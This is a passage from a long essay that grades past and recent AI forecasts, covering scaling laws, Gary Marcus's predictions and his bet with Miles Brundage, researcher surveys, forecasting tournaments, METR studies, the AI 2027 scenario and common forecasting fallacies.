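Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a cut of 11%. Another 11% cut requires a further tenfold increase, and a thousandfold increase reduces the error by only about 29%. The reports therefore had at least three possible explanations: the law might have broken down, the next step might have become too expensive, or further cuts in error might have stopped producing abilities that users noticed. Outsiders didn't have the data to tell these apart.

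OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest yet. GPT-4.5 scored 37% on problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition, compared with 9% for the older GPT-4o, so a larger training run still helped. But o3-mini, a far cheaper model that OpenAI had trained differently, scored 87%.

### Checkable problems and longer reasoning

The different training was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It begins with an ordinary language model and repeats three steps.

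1. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program checks the results, either by comparing each answer with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that the reasoning in the successful attempts becomes more likely.

If a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁶) of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts, so the procedure nearly always has something to reinforce. A model that never succeeds can't learn this way, so earlier spending on scaling wasn't wasted. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised one model's score on the same competition from 16% to 71%, without any human-written solutions to imitate.

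Companies also let models reason for longer before answering, so they could improve results by using more computation on each question instead of in training. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, scored 74% on the competition with one attempt per problem. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the score rose to 83%.

Marcus objected in February 2025 that these methods had improved coding and mathematics, not everything at once as GPT-4 had. That was a fair description, and the reason for it remains, since nobody has a program that can check whether a novel is good. But AI still had a lot of room to improve at coding and mathematics. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates a turning point in programming to November 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could suddenly handle much harder problems. In 2026 AI systems settled famous open questions in mathematics.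 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found such rapid progress on large software projects that its author raised the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

Progress on messy work has been slower. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a real shop, and lists complex real-world tasks among the remaining gaps. Warnings about scaling have also continued. Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) covers a long-running Stanford study that concluded in November that scaling was hitting limits.

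### Scoring the essay on three readings

On the narrowest reading, Marcus claimed that scaling pure language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. This has held up well. Every leading company added other methods, and none reached human-level AI by scaling alone. The view he opposed was popular enough that its slogan, "scale is all you need", appeared on a T-shirt, as Marcus recalls in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*. But companies turned to reinforcement learning because it was a cheaper way to improve their models, so nobody has tested how far pure scaling could go.

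Most people took the title to mean that progress built on deep learning was about to stall, which is the natural reading. If Marcus meant that, he was wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year after the essay, and the far more capable systems of 2025 and 2026 still have large neural networks at their core. Marcus has conceded a little. In *Two years later*, written on the essay's second anniversary, he said he would change little except to update the examples and "slightly" soften the title. In 2025 he wrote that he had been agnostic about how many more leaps there would be, and that he had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from web searches, might work.

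He also expected the failures he named to persist, and the record on that is mixed. Current models don't describe grape juice as deadly, and they have gone from struggling with arithmetic to solving competition problems. But they still produce confident fabrications, which were his most important complaint. Specific examples tend to disappear within a few years, while the general type of failure becomes rarer without vanishing, so both he and his critics can always find evidence for their side. A fairer test would track the error rate on new, unpublished questions each year.

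In 2024 he graded his own essay generously, going through it line by line and marking almost everything "still true" or "pending". On driverless cars, he wrote that there was "still no commercial rollout", although Waymo had been running a public service in Phoenix since 2020.

### The defence that current systems are hybrids

Marcus now says events have proved him right about symbolic methods. In a 9 May post, Marcus (2026) wrote that many people misremember the essay or never read it. He said he had argued that scaling language models alone would not produce AGI and that developers would need to add symbolic tools. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which combines a language model with conventional software. After its source code leaked, he pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a section with 486 branch points that he said McCarthy and Minsky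 would have recognised at once. In another post, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and called the product's success "complete vindication".

Marcus's essay did call for hybrids, with four reasons and several examples, so critics who remember only a prediction of doom are being unfair. But his summary leaves out the essay's statement that deep learning might already be running into scaling limits. It also leaves out his forecast that deep learning would prove "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs, which does not fit Claude Code, where the neural network is more than a tiny part.

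Marcus's definition of a hybrid has also become very broad. All software contains if-then statements, and OpenAI surrounded GPT-3 with conventional code, yet he used GPT-3 as his chief example of what was wrong with deep learning. In 2025 he counted DeepSeek's use of fixed rules to grade answers during training as hybrid. Those rules help train the network but do none of the reasoning when someone uses it.

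He has a better case when a model writes a short program to do a calculation and an ordinary computer runs it, because the computer supplies the exactness he said networks lacked. But the network still decides what to calculate and writes the program, whereas the builders of expert systems had to write the rules themselves.

Marcus goes further and says that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is a hybrid. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, and the jump that Fowler describes came nine months later with a new model, Opus 4.5, though he credits the combination of the model and Claude Code. Anthropic was also improving the software during those months, so the timing doesn't isolate the model's effect. It does suggest that the network accounted for much of the gain, and networks improve partly because of scale, as well as reinforcement learning.

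### Marcus's dated predictions

Since 2024 Marcus has published forecasts with deadlines, which are much easier to grade. In March 2024 he made seven for that year, including price wars, modest profits and no massive advance. In *Review of past predictions*, he counted all seven as roughly right, with a possible exception for o3, which OpenAI announced in December. He also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding. It raised one that valued the company at over $150 billion.

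Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. He later judged that 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones had come true. That is about the success rate "high confidence" should imply, although he was grading himself and several of the predictions were safe, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue. Others were bold by the standards of the time. For example, he predicted that there would be no AGI in 2025, while Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any individual human by about the end of that year.

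| Prediction | Made | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2025 | Start of 2025 | Right |
| Valuations of big AI companies could start falling in 2025 (medium confidence) | Start of 2025 | Wrong; they rose steeply |
| Simple prompts will still defeat image generators at the end of 2027 | July 2025 | Open |
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2025 | Open |
| AI will be an issue in the 2026 US midterm elections | End of 2025 | Right |
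| People will remember 2025 as the peak of an AI bubble | End of 2025 | Too early to say |

Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man?*, wrote on 16 November that the bubble seemed to have popped. Shares in Oracle, a large supplier of computing to OpenAI, had fallen about 61% since September 2025, when he said the peak had been reached. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, adds that prices are lower, competition is fiercer and profits are still elusive, as he forecast in 2023. These are reasonable claims about the business, but they don't bear on whether the technology has stalled, since the internet kept improving after internet companies' shares crashed in 2000.

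### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's most informative forecast is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts
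- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel of judges will decide who wins the bet.

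At these stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, while Marcus needs only about 9%. As both men pointed out, the terms are therefore strong evidence of Brundage's confidence but say very little about Marcus's. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, which implies an average loss for him of about $16,000.

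Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor marked this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. She thought AI could perhaps do the reading task, but not four of the ten.

The bet is still open, and Brundage's position has improved. The software projects that Redwood Research describes and the computer-checked proofs of 2026 are close to two of the tasks, and the judges could consider the mathematical results for the "Nobel-calibre" task. But Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks. If the judges decide that AI can't write prize-winning books or screenplays, it has to succeed at every other task, including the ones that forbid any invented fact or any bug.

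## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and company deadlines, 2016 to 2026

Most of the failed forecasts described so far came from people who chose to make them publicly. Since 2016, researchers have also asked large groups fixed questions about AI and recorded every answer. These groups mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at tests and mathematics, but company executives were still promising results earlier than they could deliver them.

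### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The main question was about machines that could, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI because it includes physical work.

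In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2061, 45 years ahead. This was close to the median of 50 years in Michie's 1972 poll. By 2022 the date had moved only one year, to 2060. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and in the autumn of 2023 the forecast moved up to 2047.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about every occupation instead of every task. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the date for occupations was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for tasks. They also asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by a particular year. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

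People who answer nearly the same question so differently don't have a firm date in mind, so the median deserves little weight and the range is more useful. The 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and only a 50% chance by 2047, and a forecast that wide is hard to call overconfident.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, held a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants answered 172 questions. They were either specialists in these subjects or superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether the best short-run forecasters held particular views about long-run risks.

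The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Four were about how well AI would do on tests, and both groups gave low probabilities to the actual results.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
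| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. A forecast of 2.3% therefore gives a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. The four misses all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones.

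Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least thirty times the actual amount.

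Across all 38 of the tournament's questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The institute notes that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

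Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so the tournament doesn't show that people who think AI will probably cause a catastrophe forecast better or worse than people who dismiss the danger. With only 38 questions and small differences in skill between groups, a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

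### The LEAP panel and METR's time horizons

In 2025 the institute began putting new questions every month to a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP. The institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

The panel soon made the same kind of error as the tournament. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five instead of the expected two. The forecast was too low, but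 the size of the gap is imprecise with so few problems.

Another question used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

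Those answers imply that the horizon would double about every seven months. Earlier that month the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about six hours by the end of December. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. As in the tournament, extending the recent trend would have produced a better forecast than the median answer.

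In the panel's long-run forecast, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039. Because the forecast is about panel members' opinions, a dispute over the definition of AGI could delay the date even if the technology had arrived.

### Millennium Prize problems

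In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. In another survey, in December 2024, the median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The LEAP panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving one by 2027. Benjamin Todd, a writer who had joined the panel, gave 7%, which he now calls "woefully off".

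A few people expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem sooner than it did. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would do so in 2025. His forecast was about eight months too early, while the researchers' median was 28 years too late.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, known as a blowup. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an example of a blowup in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, speeding up until the equations break down, while its total energy stays finite. The official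 statement of the problem allows such a force, so one example is enough to solve the problem.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once, using a model that OpenAI had not released. Staff told some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a blowup. The groups also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. Another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

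Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed blowups from an infinite series of layers. Each layer was harmless and its force was smooth, but their combined force was too irregular for the prize problem. The agents found a way to keep the combined force smooth.

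Credit is also disputed. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several related problems with AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies having seen it but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Both teams relied on AI, so the forecasts were wrong whoever is right about credit. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the cost of computing and electricity at $10 million or more.

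On 20 November Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with unreleased Claude models. Armstrong and Sotala had used this conjecture as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. That was a reasonable guess, since an AI can train on problems with known answers and check its work. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who foresaw the change. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

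### Why benchmark scores rise so suddenly

Forecasters underestimated progress partly because benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. If models improve steadily, their scores usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Someone who looks only at percentage points will think models are barely improving while scores are low.

We can put the changes on a more even scale by converting each score *p* (as a fraction) to log-odds:

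log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Change in score | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |

On this scale, the step from 2% to 4% is nearly as big as the step from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as big as the step from 10% to 12%. Todd says he did not fully appreciate this when he made his early forecasts.

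FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, shows how much the choice between percentage points and log-odds matters. The best score was 2% in late 2024, about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A forecaster at the end of 2025 who extended that year's progress by nine months in percentage points would have added three-quarters of the year's 39-point gain, or 29 points, and predicted 70%. In log-odds, the score had risen by 3.51, from −3.89 to −0.38. Adding three-quarters of that gain, or 2.63, gives 2.25, which is a score of about 90%.

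That is close to 94%, but the result depends on the starting score. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and starting from 24%, the same method gives only 55%. The S-curve therefore explains some of the surprise, and accelerating progress explains the rest. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

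### Accurate forecasts for 2025

One large group did much better. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared their median answers with the results. Where o3 changed the best score while the survey was open, the table gives both figures.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
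|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too low on two other benchmarks, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Verified, some of them had argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. They applied the lesson of the previous section and still forecast too high, so reasoning from the S-curve doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either.

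The survey's forecasters had an easier task than those in the 2022 tournament because they were predicting one year ahead instead of three and had already seen ChatGPT and the first reasoning models. They were also an unusual group. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Forecasters who expected such machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner, which suggests that the group's good results did not come mainly from expecting fast progress in a year when progress was fast.

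Their forecasts about revenue and public opinion were worse than their benchmark forecasts. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, which explains part of the gap. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

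### METR's trial with programmers

Even experts can overestimate how useful AI will be in practice. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment that randomly assigned which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI tools for. Specialists in economics and machine learning predicted that the tools would shorten the work by nearly 40%. The programmers also expected to be faster, and afterwards still thought they had been. In fact, they took 19% longer with the tools, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026).

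METR (2025) was concerned that people would conclude from the result that AI tools were useless in general. Its own tests had recently shown AI systems completing tasks that take people one to two hours, and improving fast. The programmers in the trial were very experienced, so the tools had less to offer them than they might a beginner.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for programmers returning from the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

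The experiment had also run into trouble, because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Those who expected the most benefit from AI were the most likely to stay away or withhold the relevant tasks, so the measured gain was probably too small. METR called the data unreliable and planned a different design (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). METR thinks the AI of late 2025 probably did speed programmers up, but doesn't know by how much. The experts' forecast was badly wrong for the tools it concerned, but the result went out of date within about a year.

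Asking programmers directly is not a good substitute, since those in the first trial overestimated the effect by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) recommends that future surveys define the measure carefully and preferably question managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff.

### One wrong number in the biological-anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI would transform society. Her model, known as biological anchors, used estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a comparable AI. It then projected when cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms would make that training affordable. The middle estimate was around 2050.

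Scott Alexander, replying to readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, writes that as far as he can tell, nearly everything in Cotra's model was roughly correct except the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra took that rate from the only study available at the time and rounded it down. Alexander thinks the study's figure was so low that rounding it up would still have given a date far too late.

The effect of such an error grows every year. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every two and a half years, the requirement is 16 times smaller after ten years. If they halve it every eight months, it is about 33,000 times smaller. A model with accurate estimates for brains, chips and budgets can therefore still be wrong by decades.

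One reader suggested that social pressure had shaped the forecast. If Cotra's colleagues would have found an earlier date hard to accept, a better figure for algorithmic progress might have led her to adjust some other number until the answer looked reasonable again. When she later moved her forecast earlier, she listed about five reasons, and none was just a faster rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that she had room to adjust the model, but not that social pressure made her do so. Alexander looked into the idea and came to believe it less. It is almost impossible to test, and it could explain any forecast that turned out to be conventional.

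The 2050 forecast has not strictly been proved wrong, because human-level AI has not arrived. Cotra was also not a poor forecaster in general; she came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey.

### Musk, Altman and Amodei

Company leaders made bolder claims, usually with short deadlines. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* marks this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. In 2025 he said superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". He had also said "next year for sure" in 2019, when he predicted a million robotaxis. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no AI meets his definition of superintelligence.

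Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. That seems a little harsh, because he wrote "may" and was roughly right about programming, though too early about most other work. Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025, while agents that book trips or order food attracted few users that year.

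In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September 2025, the forecast had proved false for the software industry as a whole. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's own code contributions in September 2026. So the forecast came true at one company, whose staff probably use AI more than almost anyone, and it took 18 months instead of six. The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of its share of the work, since programmers still have to decide what to build and check the result.

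Todd compared the groups of forecasters in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that most company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months usually happened in six to 18 months. Amodei's claim fits the slow end of that range if we count only Anthropic. Musk's claim falls outside it, and the driverless-car executives of the 2010s were much further off.

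*2025 in AI predictions* reaches the opposite conclusion, that most of the forecasts that could be graded were too optimistic. The two reviews looked at different people. Jessica Taylor collected striking public claims, which she acknowledges favours optimists, while Todd relied largely on surveys that everyone on a panel answered. But Todd's questions were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, where progress was fastest. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026. Todd may also have been too optimistic about the leading AI companies' combined revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

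### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. The year 2027 was roughly the project's single most likely date, and its approximate median for an AI that could match a company's best programmers was 2028. Many readers still took 2027 as the project's prediction. The story's many specific numbers make it unusually easy to check.

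Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measure, they divided the actual pace of progress by the pace in the story. The overall result was about 65%. At that pace, a change the story placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%.

Some parts of the story were far too fast. The forecast was for the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. Other parts were slightly too slow, such as OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped related predictions so that one topic would not dominate. Without this grouping, the average would have been 75% even in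 February. They graded themselves, but they published every number and chose the less flattering average. For such a detailed story, a pace of 65% to 75% is a good result.

They have had more trouble forecasting what comes next. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's dates hardly changed, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident".

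Less than three months later they changed their minds. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of "AI 2027". Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this had been less than 4%.

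In the 10 November update, all the forecasters predicted that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo, who expected an AI able to replace the best researchers sooner than the others did, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

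The August model gave this outcome less than a 4% chance, which is some evidence that the model was overconfident, though one such event proves little. The revision also depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. At the low end, there would be little speed-up for the model to explain. Most of the methods used to check the new date pointed to 2027 or the first half of 2028, but several of them extend the same few months of data and would all fail if the recent speed-up proved temporary. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a long pause would make it impossible to grade.

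## The reasoning errors the cases share

People who expected AI too soon mostly made different mistakes from people who expected it too late. The best-known list of these mistakes, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), covers only the first group. The paper describes four fallacies that make researchers too hopeful: treating a narrow success as a step towards general intelligence, assuming that tasks people find easy are easy for machines, being misled by the human-sounding names they give their programs, and assuming that intelligence needs a brain but no body. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finished the paper about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and some parts of it have held up better than others.

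### Errors that made AI seem too near

*A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits Bar-Hillel with identifying the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success begins a continuous path to solving the full problem. The inference fails when the full problem contains an obstacle that the simple version left out. The Georgetown–IBM sentences left out most of the ambiguity of Russian, and a program with 750 rules has far fewer conflicts between rules than one with 6,200. Muehlhauser quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he arrived as a student in 1974. A few years later the demonstrations had "turned out to be just that", because the methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

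But a first step sometimes does lead to further progress. Mitchell's examples of the fallacy are claims that Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 were steps towards general AI. Deep Blue and Watson led to little, but GPT-3's successors now write software and prove theorems. One difference is that Kaplan and colleagues had already measured language models of many sizes and found steady improvement, whereas Dostert had only a single demonstration.

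Forecasters also judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it is for a person. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". He thought this was because animals have been evolving the ability to see and move for about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People therefore see without effort and find reasoning hard, even if seeing takes far more computation.

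The Dartmouth organisers made this error when they expected ordinary English to be manageable. I. J. Good avoided it in 1962, when he expected that building a machine as intelligent as a lizard would be the hardest part, but the date he predicted was still wrong.

Moravec's paradox is itself a doubtful guide. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, and researchers mostly talk about two of the four possible kinds. These are some of Narayanan's examples:

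| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for AI | Judging how bright a picture is | Searching the web |
| Hard for AI | Playing soccer | Predicting stock prices |

Nobody writes papers about measuring brightness, which is easy for both people and AI, and few serious researchers try to predict stock prices, which is hard for both. If people leave out these two kinds of tasks, the remaining ones will seem to show that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. People misjudged Go in a similar way, because expert players could not explain what they saw.

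Narayanan also thinks the paradox has made researchers too confident about machine reasoning, which he considered "still very much unsolved" in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. He suggested that AI might be held back where it can't get fast and accurate feedback. The mathematical results of 2026 count against part of his view but fit this explanation better, because a computer can check a proof but not a legal argument.

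A third error is to treat success at one task, or in one demonstration, as success at the whole job. It differs from the first-step fallacy because the machine may already do the task perfectly well. Hinton's prediction about radiologists is the clearest case. The early chess researchers made a broader version of the error by treating chess as the core of intelligence, and the driverless-car executives read too much into good demonstrations on ordinary roads.

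The name of a program can also make it seem more capable than it is. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later chaired the panel on a possible "AI winter", complained that researchers called parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and so assumed what they needed to show. He called such names wishful mnemonics. He suggested that a researcher rename the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. According to C2 Wiki, he thought Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Newell and Simon had been more careful in naming the field, which they wanted to call "complex information processing" instead of "artificial intelligence".

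McDermott's paper also describes the habit of building version I of a program, identifying its faults, and then behaving as if version II already existed. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, enjoyed this example most. Cyc comes close to this, because learning by reading was always planned for its next stage.

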